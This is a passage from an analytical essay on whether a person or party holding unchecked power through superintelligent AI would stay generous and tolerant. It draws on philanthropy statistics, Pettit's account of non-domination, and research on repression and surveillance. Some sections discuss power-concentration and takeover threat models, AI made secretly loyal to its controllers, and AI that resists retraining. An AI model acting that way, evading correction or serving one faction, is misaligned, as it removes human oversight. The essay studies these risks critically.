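Even a small share could still be enough. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 0.26 percent of it would be 2.6 times everything the world produces today. Aid budgets are therefore poor evidence that people would go hungry under an unchecked victor. They give more reason to think that the share is unreliable, since it fell by about a quarter in a single year when one large donor decided to give less.

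### What rich people give

For billionaires, giving comes even closer to costing nothing. Forbes magazine estimated in 2025 that the 400 richest Americans had given away $319 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.6 percent of their wealth (*Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*, republished by Graphic Online). The share had been 5 percent a year earlier, and since then their combined fortunes had grown by $1.2 trillion and their lifetime giving by $32 billion. *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire* (2026), a post by Alex Mark, reports that Forbes put the share at 4 percent in September 2026, after a year in which their wealth rose by 21 percent.

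Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, not money still in the donors' own foundations, so its totals understate what donors intend to give. But this doesn't explain why the 400 differ so much. In 2025, 40 percent of them had given less than 1 percent of their wealth, and just eleven had given a fifth or more. The investor George Soros had given away an estimated 76 percent of his fortune by July 2026, as Sydney Lake reported in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (2026). Musk had given 0.06 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*.

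Either man could donate another billion dollars without giving up any ordinary comfort, so the difference between them must come mostly from what they want. Musk also fits the argument from unlimited projects, since he has said for years that he is accumulating wealth to settle Mars. He is only one case, but he is the richest man in the world, and an unchecked victor might well be more like him than like the average millionaire.

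Wanting to give may not be enough either. In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Fortune (2025) reported that by 2025 only one couple among the living people who had signed in the first year, Laura and John Arnold, had given half. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had given half before their deaths. The original American signers had become almost four times as rich, according to another Fortune article from 2025. Living signers haven't broken their promise, because they can still keep it in their wills. But an unchecked victor with very good medicine might live for a very long time, which would delay any gift left in a will.

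Buffett's giving shows how little sacrifice a large gift can require. In *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire* (2026), Jermaine Fowler recalls him saying in 2010 that he had never given up a meal, a film or a holiday to give. Fowler reports that Buffett died in December 2026 more than twice as rich as when he made his pledge, and that 99 percent of the fortune, over $150 billion, will go to foundations run by his children. Fowler thinks this makes the gift less admirable, but people who might have to live under an unchecked victor can take it as good news that someone will give away nearly everything when it requires no sacrifice, even if they would prefer not to wait until the end of his life.

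### A letter for Joost

Comparing rich and poor donors can't easily show who is more willing to give, because the same gift is a larger sacrifice for a poor person. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (2021), the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested generosity in a way that made the sacrifice nearly equal. Wearing Dutch postal company uniforms, they delivered envelopes to the wrong addresses, 180 to rich households and 180 to poor ones in the same city. The rich households had about €2.5 million in wealth on average, and the poor ones about €27,000.

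Anyone who picked up an envelope could see through the paper that it held a card from a grandfather to a man called Joost, along with €5 or €20. Half the envelopes held the money as cash, and the other half held a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use, so keeping it brought no gain. People the researchers surveyed said that sending the letter on took about three minutes. Nobody who picked up an envelope knew they were being watched.

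| Contents of envelope | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| All envelopes | 81% | 38% |

Poor households were much less likely to return cash than a card they couldn't use, which suggests that some of them needed the money. Their return rate also fell by about eight percentage points with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, *Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (2017), the economists found no difference in how much rich and poor people cared about others once their model allowed for financial pressure and for how much an extra euro is worth to each group.

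This is some of the best evidence for the optimists. It suggests that poor people would act more kindly if they became rich, even if their character didn't change. But the published version is more cautious. Even after controlling for payday and distance to the mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues found that rich households were 31 percentage points more likely to return the transfer cards, and they say their data can't identify the reason. Education or respect for social norms might explain part of the gap.

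In a further test, the researchers promised each household €20 for posting an enclosed envelope as part of a dull study of the mail. Poor households posted 60 percent of these envelopes and rich ones 69 percent. The rich had been more likely to post a grandfather's gift to Joost than an envelope that earned them €20. The favour was easy for them, but they also seem to have cared whom it was for.

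Still, 19 percent of the envelopes sent to rich households never came back, though returning one took little effort. Those households were rich by ordinary standards and had no power over Joost. Returning his letter meant giving a named person something that already belonged to him, and then the job was done. Philanthropy has no such end point, which may be one reason billionaires put it off. For a victor, leaving people their homes and sunlight would be more like returning the letter, while sharing the galaxies would be more like philanthropy.

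The economists' 2017 paper cites American donation figures in which richer households were much more likely to give, but on average gave only a modestly larger share of their income. About 30 percent of households with incomes below $15,000 gave to charity, compared with 91 percent of those above $200,000. Among the households that gave, the poorer group gave 3.6 percent of their income and the richer group 1.8 percent. If we include the households that gave nothing, the averages are roughly 1.1 and 1.6 percent.

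### Eleven out of four hundred

Optimists can fairly reply that although billionaires give little on average, only a few of them need to be generous. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, gave about $7 billion in 2025. That was more than a third of the money given in very large US gifts that year (Lake, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*, 2026). It was also more than Musk, Bezos, Larry Ellison or Larry Page had given in their whole lives, by the count IBTimes UK used. Scott Alexander once imagined Page ruling the world, but charities that Page ignored could still get money from MacKenzie Scott, because she didn't need his permission to spend it.

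Under an unchecked victor she would need it, and she would depend on one person's character. A victor picked at random from Forbes's 2025 list would have about a 3 percent chance of having given away a fifth or more, and a 40 percent chance of having given less than 1 percent. After enough growth, even a stingy victor could keep everyone comfortable, but several people on the list admit that they have never given anything, and if one of them held everything, there would be nobody else to ask.

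Even when there are many donors, others may not make up the difference when one cuts its aid. When the United States cut its aid in 2025, 25 of the other 33 donors in the OECD group cut theirs too. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia are especially exposed because they get most of their aid from the United States. Under an unchecked victor, every country would depend on a single donor in the same way.

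## The case for an outcome that is comfortable but unfree

A victor might keep people on Earth fed and leave them alone, but still refuse to share power or access to space. In October 2025, AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney described a future of this kind, in which the CCP, China's ruling party, controls superintelligence and, through it, the settlement of space. He tentatively expects people's average welfare to be fairly high, and thinks they might have somewhat more personal freedom than people in China have today. But he expects one or a few party leaders to keep all the power, and the world to miss out on most of the future's potential value.

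His reasons for expecting comfort are partly economic. Centrally planned economies have innovated less than market ones, but he thinks superintelligence might let a planner process information as well as a market does. Even if it didn't, the planner would probably avoid another Great Leap Forward. He also expects some extra freedom, because rulers who can't be overthrown have less reason to police speech.

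Delaney also argues that the persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs, which he calls deeply tragic, would barely affect total welfare. In a future with trillions of people, he expects nearly everyone to be culturally Han Chinese, because the party might assimilate minorities by force or give them little part in settling space. He says this future looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake. It also looks worse to the minorities. Average welfare across trillions of later people can be high even if the victor destroyed whole cultures.

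Delaney worries most about losing moral progress. Over recent centuries people have come to take more account of the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and his impression is that most of these changes began in the West. He thinks the best futures may look very strange to us, and that a society open to argument is more likely to find them. He doesn't blame Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of it and has become liberal and democratic. But if the system of government is at fault, an American victor who answered to nobody might stifle moral progress too. One reader of the essay expected any economy run by superintelligence to consist largely of copies of one AI, all with the same values, which would leave little pluralism whoever won.

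Delaney also doubts how much the extra freedom would be worth, because speech that cannot change anything may add little to a good life. This seems to undervalue private speech. People pray, flirt, tell jokes and complain about their families without hoping to change the government, and they would miss this if a censor stopped them. He has a point about political speech. Campaigners against the British slave trade in the 1780s wanted Parliament to abolish it, and in 1807 Parliament did. Under an unchecked victor, similar campaigners could perhaps publish the same pamphlets, but they would have to persuade a ruler who could safely ignore them.

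### A reserve for humans

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025), a set of notes on how AI might put a few people in charge of everything, prompted an online discussion of whether slightly altruistic rulers would protect everyone else. One participant thought this plausible and did not expect concentrated power to kill everyone, but thought it more likely that the Earth would become something like a nature reserve for humans than that the stars would be shared fairly. People willing to seize power may also have different values from people who refuse to, so some values might disappear completely, including those of the most scrupulous altruists.

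The reserve need not be poor, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries far more power than humanity uses now. But the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so dividing them equally would give each person alive today at least twelve stars.

Some people would choose this arrangement freely. They propose keeping the Earth for ordinary human life and using the rest of the cosmos to do as much good as possible, since people who want a house and a garden don't need other galaxies. Critics reply that these people would also be giving up the stars for their descendants, who may need another star when the Sun dies and find them all already owned.

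A similar dispute followed *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the arrival of advanced AI goes well. In its epilogue, some people buy up other people's galaxies, and the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights in space. This leaves a permanent underclass that is rich by the standards of 2026. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* ranks that future above at least 95 percent of the outcomes its author expects, but rejects permanent inequality as a default. The wealthy end up in control because people can trade claims to space for assets on Earth, and whoever designs the claims could forbid that trade. An unchecked victor might never issue any claims, and one who wanted to be fair would still have to decide whether people could sell them.

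### The kindly master

People on the reserve might do almost anything they liked, but philosophers disagree about whether this would make them free. Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, where a person is free if nobody has shut any of them, including those she doesn't want to use. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he leaves them all open, she gets through only because he lets her. Pettit therefore thinks freedom requires both open doors and no doorkeeper, an idea known as non-domination.

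He traces this idea to ancient Rome, where people thought that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree. In an interview with Persuasion, he explained that for the Romans, being free meant not having a boss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that if freedom only means that nobody interferes, a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side becomes freer as he gets better at it. Most people would say his life has improved but he is no freer. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

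Colonies are a closer parallel to the scenario because the master is a government. Suppose an empire barely governs one of its colonies. The colonists rebel and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. They now face more interference, but many people would say they are freer. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that Britain's American colonists lived in servitude, even though Britain governed them lightly, because a power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

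Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, applies the idea to speech. If an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time, Pettit says the worker has latitude but not liberty. The freedom that Delaney predicts under the CCP would be latitude in this sense, no matter how many people used it.

Pettit counts people as free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A victor could do a lot to help its subjects meet this test among themselves. A worker with a secure income needn't fear her employer, and a wife whom the police reliably protect needn't fear her husband. But Pettit notes that any state strong enough to protect people like this is probably strong enough to dominate them. The victor's subjects might then have less to fear from one another than people do now, but depend wholly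 on the victor. Someone with a violent husband could reasonably welcome that exchange.

Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks the deeper complaint is about inferiority, or one person ranking beneath another. As Pettit reads him, unequal power makes the weaker person inferior only if the stronger one uses or welcomes that power, or the weaker one submits to it. A victor that neither used nor enjoyed its power might therefore stop making others its inferiors, though by Pettit's standard it would still dominate them.

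### Would a reliable gift be enough?

People who understand freedom as non-interference have a good reply to this. A woman under the victor's rule might marry whom she likes, write what she likes and die at 90 without the victor ever having stopped her from doing anything. It is hard to name much she would have lacked, apart from a say in who ruled her. Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination is only another name for being secure against interference. If so, a victor who was certain to be kind would leave people free.

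Pettit answers that people can seek security by hoping for a better master, which books of advice for princes were once meant to produce. They can also seek it by reducing the master's power or their dependence on him, which is what republicans want.

Another objection is that non-domination is impossible. Even in the best republic, a large enough group of citizens could band together and enslave the rest, so it seems nobody has ever been free. But domination comes in degrees, and Pettit takes into account how difficult and dangerous it would be for someone to interfere. A majority that wanted to enslave a minority would have to organise, persuade its own members and risk a civil war, whereas an unchecked victor would only have to give an order.

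Non-interference still matters, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates every detail of its members' lives by publicly known rules that no one can bend. Nobody there has arbitrary power, but most people would hate living there. Some would surely prefer to live under an easygoing victor, and I see no contradiction in saying they would be less free but better off that way.

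The two views of freedom lead to different conclusions only when the gift is reliable. If the victor might take it back, someone who cares only about interference also has reason to worry.

### Changes of mind and successors

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the victor withdraws people's liberty. The chance that people still have their liberty is 37 percent after a century and below 1 percent after 500 years. With very good medicine, people alive at the victory might live long enough to lose their liberty.

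An optimist can fairly object that the risk of the ruler's generosity ending need not stay constant. A ruler who has been kind for 200 years is probably kind by nature. If the risk were 10 percent in the first decade and halved each decade after that, the generosity would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

But that reassurance applies to one person, and a successor would inherit the same power without the same record. If each new ruler had a 10 percent chance of being cruel, the chance of at least one cruel ruler among seven would be slightly more than half. The first victor could reduce this risk by choosing an heir carefully, with superintelligent advice, or by using medicine to live long enough not to need one.

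A single cruel ruler could also do permanent damage. He could order the machines to obey only people like himself, or kill those who might have benefited from a kinder heir. A kind ruler who keeps unlimited power leaves both options open to whoever comes next, so even a victor that trusts itself has a reason to want limits on its power.

The gift could also shrink without anyone deciding to end it. A participant in the discussion of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* imagines an allowance that buys less each year, as the rulers find uses for the resources that they consider worthier. People become depressed about the future and have fewer children, and some retreat into artificial pleasure. Others riot, which gives the rulers an excuse for bloodshed. But after thousandfold growth, trimming the allowance would free up very little, so this story mainly fits rulers whose projects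 always need more resources.

### What could bind a victor

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* lists the checks that limit powerful people today: laws, elections, and the spread of money, weapons and the ability to earn a living among many people. Most people can also get information, and the truth is often more convincing than lies. Losing one of these checks makes it easier to remove the others. An unchecked victor has escaped them all, so any new limit would have to be in place before the victory or be one the victor accepts voluntarily.

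AI could be trained to refuse certain orders from anyone, such as orders to jail critics or cancel an election. This would relax the scenario's assumption that the AI does whatever its controller intends. Developers would have to do this while courts and legislatures could still inspect their work, because the few people who control the training could otherwise make the AI secretly loyal to themselves.

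The refusals would also have to cover indirect routes. A victor could tell the AI to build a more obedient replacement, or split a purge into steps that each looked like routine administration. An AI that resisted all retraining would be harder to corrupt, but nobody could correct it if its rules turned out to be bad. It might preserve today's form of democracy forever and prevent people from finding a better one. By Pettit's standard, people would also have traded a human master for an artificial one, unless they kept some control over the AI.

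Another possibility is to divide control of the machines, for example by requiring three institutions to approve any use of force against civilians. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of backing a tyrannical order, all three would back it only one time in a thousand. But a victorious party would probably fill all three with its own members, whose decisions would not be independent.

Giving powerful AI to everyone would spread force more widely, but it could also help terrorists build terrible weapons. Governments would therefore want a monopoly at least until they had installed defences, and whoever held the monopoly could keep finding reasons to extend it. If force were successfully divided, no victor would be unchecked, so a winner would have to give up much of what it had won.

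Promises are easiest to get from a leading state while it still has rivals, because they have something to trade. It could offer them self-government and a tenth of the resources of space if they stopped racing, and both sides might prefer this to a war. But the leader would have to keep its promise after the others had lost the means to punish it for breaking its word. Delaney thinks this problem makes war over superintelligence more likely than war over most things, even between rational states.

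Such a promise would still be worth something, because many people feel bound by their word. A leader who had sworn an oath in public might be ashamed to break it, although shame has less force when the leader also controls the news. The two sides could do better by building the terms into the AI and inspecting each other's systems before either disarmed. But the inspectors would have to predict how an AI would behave once its owner had no rivals, and nobody could have tested that beforehand.

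### Why tolerance may matter more than shared goals

If all these arrangements failed, people would depend on the victor's own values. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives reasons to care at least as much about whether the victor respects boundaries as about whether it wants the same things people do.

He imagines a sect of people who mainly want to make paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and store the paperclips in their own garages. They are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and they come to own most of the future by entirely honest means. Nearly all the galaxies become paperclips, but everyone else keeps a secure "backyard", very large by today's standards, where they can live as they please.

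Carlsmith compares the paperclip lovers with a strict utilitarian who wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible. Most people like pleasure far more than paperclips, so the utilitarian's goal is closer to their own. But human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a utilitarian who took the theory literally would use their atoms to produce more of it, while the paperclip lovers would leave people alone.

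People are protected from the sect because it lacks what Carlsmith calls "meddling preferences", meaning wishes about what others do with things that are properly theirs. By this standard, Delaney's imagined CCP does badly if it assimilates minorities by force, even if it makes their grandchildren rich. An American victor would also do badly if it forced everyone to live by its own idea of freedom.

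Carlsmith calls the paperclip future a catastrophic waste of what the galaxies could have held, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property. He also accepts that tolerance has limits, since nobody may torture children or digital minds, even on their own property. The inhabitants of a world could respect property and obey the law after love and joy had vanished from it, so somebody with enough power has to care about love and joy as well.

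Tolerance might also lead a victor to share power. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that programmers able to take over the world with AI should have it act on humanity's extrapolated volition instead of imposing their own values. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better, as far as those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky's reasons included fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons might require including AIs whose interests matter morally, even if their values differ from ours. A victor would need to be unusually tolerant to accept either version, because both would mean giving up the final say.

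People have often had practical reasons to be tolerant as well. Tolerance lets groups of roughly equal strength live together without fighting, and free societies attract talented people, including the German scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb instead of Hitler's. An unchecked victor with superintelligent AI would have no equals to keep peace with and would not need foreign scientists. Carlsmith also stipulates that everyone somehow knows the paperclip lovers will keep respecting other people's backyards once they dominate. With a real victor, people would have to judge this from how it behaved when it still had rivals.

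## Whether a ruler without rivals would still be afraid

Delaney's hope for somewhat more freedom under the CCP assumes that rulers need an iron fist only when they are afraid of losing power. An ordinary dictator fears free speech partly because it lets angry people learn how many others are angry and act together. If machines do the fighting, ten million people acting together might be no more dangerous than ten. Delaney imagines tiny drones that disable anyone who attempts serious violence, so the police would have less reason to arrest people for what they say or think. Violent rebellion would stay illegal, as it is everywhere, but people could grumble freely about the government.

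He isn't confident about this, and concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure. His argument holds only if fear drives repression and a victor would stop being afraid.

### Repression with and without a challenge

Political scientists have good evidence that threats lead to repression. Christian Davenport (2007), in *State Repression and Political Order*, reviewed about forty years of research and found that every statistical study of the question showed governments repressing people who challenged them, whatever the country, period or method. He called this the Law of Coercive Responsiveness. Davenport (2015), in *Licensing Repression*, added that it is probably the only law anyone has found in research on governments and dissidents.

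Delaney also needs the reverse to be true, that governments stop repressing people when nobody challenges them. The law doesn't establish this, since a country may be quiet only because the police arrested the organisers last year. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2020) describes several studies of such preventive repression. Rory Truex found that the Chinese government anticipates occasions that might bring protesters together and cracks down beforehand. Christopher Sullivan found that police in Guatemala could destroy a movement by going after its secret organising, while attacks on open protest provoked more protest.

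Governments also react to what people believe. Davenport points out that the American government severely repressed communists between the 1930s and the 1960s, even though they mostly behaved quite tamely. He suggests this was because they wanted to replace the whole political and economic system. A victor might react the same way to critics who had no chance of success. But the American Communist Party had ties to the Soviet Union, a powerful rival, and an unchecked victor would have no such rival.

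Repression may also continue out of habit. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, a book about periods of repression between 1976 and 2006, describes repression as "sticky", meaning that it changes slowly and rarely stops unless something disturbs the ruling group. Democratisation often does this, but an unchecked victor would be harder to disturb than any government in the data. Governments persist with repression even when they can't tell whether it works. Davenport found that it sometimes reduces dissent, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect. *The States Must Be Crazy*, by Davenport and Loyle, explores this puzzle through official records of American operations against the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group.

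Some of that habit comes from the people involved, since secret policemen have careers and pensions to protect. Machines would have neither, so a victor could quickly disband a robot police force. But Davenport's review gives little reason to count on the victor wanting to. Of the features of democracy that researchers have compared, limits on the leader's power reduce repression the most, and an unchecked victor would face no such limits.

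### What the ruler can't see

A ruler may be afraid even when people like him, because he can't be sure that they do. As *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012) explains, a dictator can't use force or money to find out whether people really worship him or are only obeying orders. The emperor Nero, for example, was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did, and he often entered musical contests. A judge who disliked his playing would have had good reason to hide it, so Nero couldn't be sure that a judge's praise was sincere.

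The economist Ronald Wintrobe (2001) argues that the more people fear a dictator, the less they tell him, and the more he has to worry about what they are hiding. He concludes that repression alone can't keep any dictator secure. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator of Romania, learned this in December 1989. After riots in the city of Timișoara, his government called a rally in the capital so that he could condemn the rioters. As Milan Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him and demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, then sent in the security forces, but protests spread and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and a firing squad soon shot him and his wife.

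AI surveillance could solve this problem by showing the victor what people think of it. That might reassure a popular victor, but an unpopular one would learn exactly how many people hated it and might stay afraid.

The opposition's ignorance can also protect a dictator. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that under heavy repression, neither the dictator nor the opposition knows how popular he is. A dictator with AI surveillance would therefore do best to learn the truth himself and keep censoring so that everyone else has to guess. But he would need to hide the truth only if a well-informed opposition could act against him.

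### Who removes dictators

Crowds like the one in Bucharest bring down fewer dictators than one might think. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a regular procedure, such as an election or hereditary succession. He could clearly establish how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 |
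| A popular uprising removed him | 32 |
| He gave way to public pressure for democracy | 30 |
| An assassin killed him | 20 |
| A foreign power removed him | 16 |

Insiders therefore accounted for 68 percent of removals, and crowds and public pressure together for about 20 percent. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, report that since the Cold War coups have accounted for a smaller share and popular revolts for a larger one, partly because there are far fewer military governments. But insiders have been the main danger for most of the period, and drones that stop riots don't protect a ruler from a colleague who has the passwords to them.

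Repression could get worse if AI ended the danger from crowds but left the danger from insiders. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that leaders liberalise when the public is the greater threat and tighten their hold on power when insiders are. Without the threat from crowds, a ruler would no longer face the pressure that has made some dictators give way.

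The danger from insiders can also disappear. Svolik separates dictators whose allies could still remove them from the few who have taken so much power that nobody around them can. Joseph Stalin belonged to the second group after his purges in the late 1930s, and he died of a stroke in 1953. Yet his labour camps and colonies still held about two and a half million people in 1950, and shortly before his death the police were arresting Kremlin doctors for an imaginary plot. He did have a nuclear-armed rival abroad by then, but there was little chance that the doctors would help it invade.

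### How small a risk is small enough

A simple calculation shows why a ruler might still be afraid of very unlikely dangers. Suppose a ruler is deciding whether to allow some freedom, such as a free press. Let *v* be the value he places on allowing it, *p* the extra chance that it leads to his overthrow, and *L* what he would lose if that happened. He allows it if

*v* > *p* × *L*.

If *v* is 1 and *L* is a million, he allows a free press only if it raises the chance of overthrow by less than one in a million. Abundance makes gifts easy to afford, but it also gives him much more to lose. If it raises *L* to a billion, the increase has to be less than one in a billion.

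AI surveillance has the opposite effect because it makes overthrow less likely. Suppose the chance of overthrow was one in a million when *L* was a million, so that the expected loss was 1. If *L* rises to a billion and surveillance cuts the chance to one in ten billion, the expected loss falls to 0.1 and he allows the free press. If surveillance cuts the chance only to one in a hundred million, the expected loss rises to 10 and he bans it, even though overthrow is a hundred times less likely than before.

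Whether abundance multiplies *L* by a thousand depends on what the victor wants. We can use the earlier model of his wants, counting only what he keeps for himself and assuming that overthrow would leave him with one unit of wealth. If every unit matters to him equally, going from 1,000 units to a million makes his loss about a thousand times larger. If his satisfaction follows the logarithm of his wealth, the loss only doubles. If he has the satiable wants of the first example, it stays the same. So a ruler whose own wants are easy to satisfy has less reason to be afraid, as well as more reason to be generous.

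A ruler without rivals could still lose his life, and he would have more to lose if his doctors could keep him alive for ten thousand years. Past cruelty would also make losing power more dangerous, because it creates people who want revenge. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper on how dictatorships decay, presents a model in which repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later. A victor who killed millions to win might therefore find it harder to relax than one who won with little bloodshed.

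If the chance of overthrow were exactly zero, none of this would matter, because zero times any number is zero. In the scenario nobody can remove the victor, but the victor would have to infer that from evidence, and past experience wouldn't help much. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, a common statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that its yearly chance is below about 3 in *n*. Confirming in this way that the yearly chance of overthrow was below one in a billion would take about three billion years without an overthrow. Superintelligent advisers could give the victor better evidence, perhaps by showing that no group of people could get past its defences, but a nervous ruler might then doubt the advisers.

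### When repression costs nothing

The calculation leaves out the resources a ruler needs for repression, which used to be substantial. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of about 16 million, roughly one for every 180 people. Watching eight billion people at that ratio would take about 44 million staff, but AI could do the work with almost none.

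Let *k* be the cost of repression. The ruler now allows the free press if *v* + *k* is greater than *p* × *L*. Suppose *v* is 1, *k* is 9 and the expected loss from overthrow, *p* × *L*, is 5. He allows it, because 10 is more than 5, although he mainly wants to save money on censors. The optimists are right that abundance makes kindness nearly free, but it also makes secret police nearly free. If machines cut *k* to zero, he bans the free press, because 1 is less than 5, even though he is no more frightened or cruel than before.

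Extra wealth could make some rulers less repressive and others more so. Wintrobe distinguishes "tin-pot" dictators, who want to stay in office and enjoy it, from totalitarian ones, who want as much power over people as they can get. In his model, an economic decline makes a tin-pot dictator repress more and a totalitarian one repress less. By the same reasoning, a boom would lead a tin-pot dictator to relax, while a totalitarian one would spend some of the new money on more control.

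Repression has also depended on people willing to carry it out. In 1989 Romanian soldiers stopped defending the regime and sided with the protesters. Amodei expects machines to remove this limit on repression. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, enough to follow every citizen around.

Human enforcers are one of the things dictators fear. Svolik explains that soldiers who can crush the opposition can also turn on the government, so once a ruler can't survive without them, they demand money and influence. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who ruled Tunisia until 2011, kept his army small and badly equipped for this reason. A ruler with obedient machines would have one less thing to fear, but also one less reason to hold back, and could still be hostile to journalists.

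The victor might stop some repression because AI persuasion worked better. Amodei worries about AI companions that get to know people over years and shape their opinions, which he thinks could amount to brainwashing. A victor with such companions could abolish censorship and still hear very little criticism. Davenport warns that researchers who look only at coercion can mistake "replacement" for "reduction" when a government switches to persuasion. Someone who measured this victor's repression by counting political prisoners would make that mistake.

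### Cameras and hospital beds

China has provided a partial test of what a government does when it can watch people more closely. Some scholars expected governments to use better information to find out what people wanted and give it to them, while Xu expected more arrests.

He reasoned that a dictator faces a few radicals, who might organise a revolt, and many moderates, who might join one. If the dictator can't tell them apart, his best option is to keep the moderates content with hospitals and welfare that benefit everyone. Once he can identify the radicals through surveillance, locking them up is cheaper, and he no longer needs to spend so much on everyone else.

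Xu tested this with the Golden Shield, a national police programme that built population databases, tracked identity cards and monitored the internet. About 40 prefectures, which are groups of counties, finished the first phase by 2005, ahead of 280 others. He compared how county spending changed in the two groups. Security spending rose by 11.6 percent more in the early group by his main method, and by 3.6 percent more by a method that accounted for past spending. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the early group, while education spending showed no clear difference.

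A second phase added street cameras, which some counties received before others. Counties with cameras had nearly twice as many political arrests as would have been expected without them. The numbers were small, averaging 0.13 political prisoners per county a year, but the result held without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests were much more common. Counties with cameras also had about 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than would have been expected without them.

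This weakens the hope that better control will make a government more generous. But the study covers governments that were worried about protests and had limited budgets. Xu excluded states that live off oil or similar income, which come closest to having unlimited money. An unchecked victor would have no protests to worry about and no budget limit. It wouldn't need to arrest the radicals or buy off the moderates, so under Xu's theory it would have no reason to build prisons or hospitals. Whether it built hospitals anyway would depend on whether it cared about sick people.

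By 2017 the counties with and without cameras had similar numbers of political prisoners again. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. If the first explanation is right, a fall in arrests doesn't necessarily mean that a government has become more tolerant. A victor might arrest very few people in its second century because it had already arrested most dissidents in its first.

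### Fears that survive victory

If the victor is a party or a clique, its members can still fear one another after beating everyone else. If ten people share control of the machines, each has to worry that the other nine will lock them out. A single ruler has fewer colleagues to fear, but may wonder whether an engineer left a hidden way into the AI before the victory.

Fear inside a ruling group can lead it to repress outsiders who pose no threat. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, José Kaire (2026) studied dictatorships that opened up their economies and found that about half became more repressive. He thinks the reforms frightened party officials and officers, who expected new businesspeople and politicians to push them aside. Leaders who depended on these insiders attacked the opposition to reassure them. For example, Mexico's presidents compensated party bosses for reforms the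 bosses disliked by cracking down on opponents the presidents had tolerated for years.

A victorious party might behave the same way. Its leader could believe a free press was harmless and still jail a few editors to calm the politburo. Kaire expects this only where insiders are strong, so a leader who personally controlled the machines would not need to do it. He sees Xi Jinping moving toward such control by putting a close ally in charge of AI policy and favouring companies that share Xi's priorities. People have good reasons to fear one-man rule, but this kind of repression would probably be less common under it.

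A victor could also be afraid of what individuals might do with advanced technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but there might be a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it unless people change how they govern themselves. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from some metal, glass and a source of electricity. A few people would have made one, and governments could have stopped them only by catching them first. Bostrom considers making everyone wear a device that constantly records them. He doesn't recommend this now, but he thinks a world with easy bombs might need something like it.

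Biology may produce something similar. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as AI makes one widely possible. But over a few years and across millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that might kill millions. If one person in a million wanted to release a plague, and each had a one in a thousand chance of managing it in a given year, a world of eight billion people would have about eight plagues a year.

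Delaney's drones wouldn't be much use here, because they act when someone becomes violent, and stopping the attacker after a virus is released wouldn't stop the virus. The victor would have to watch people earlier, when they were ordering equipment or asking their AI questions. Most of its subjects might want this surveillance. It could leave free speech alone by using a system that looked only for signs that someone was making a plague. But since the AI obeys, the victor could widen the search with a single order, and a worried victor might also watch people who praised plagues.

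This fear applies much less to free housing and medical care than to powerful AI, biology laboratories and spaceships, which people could use to overthrow a government. A thousand-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 100,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons combined, and a resentful owner could aim it at the Earth. A cautious victor might therefore make people very comfortable but keep them at home. It could lend them ships programmed to avoid collisions, but it would still control those ships.

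### Deng Xiaoping's limit

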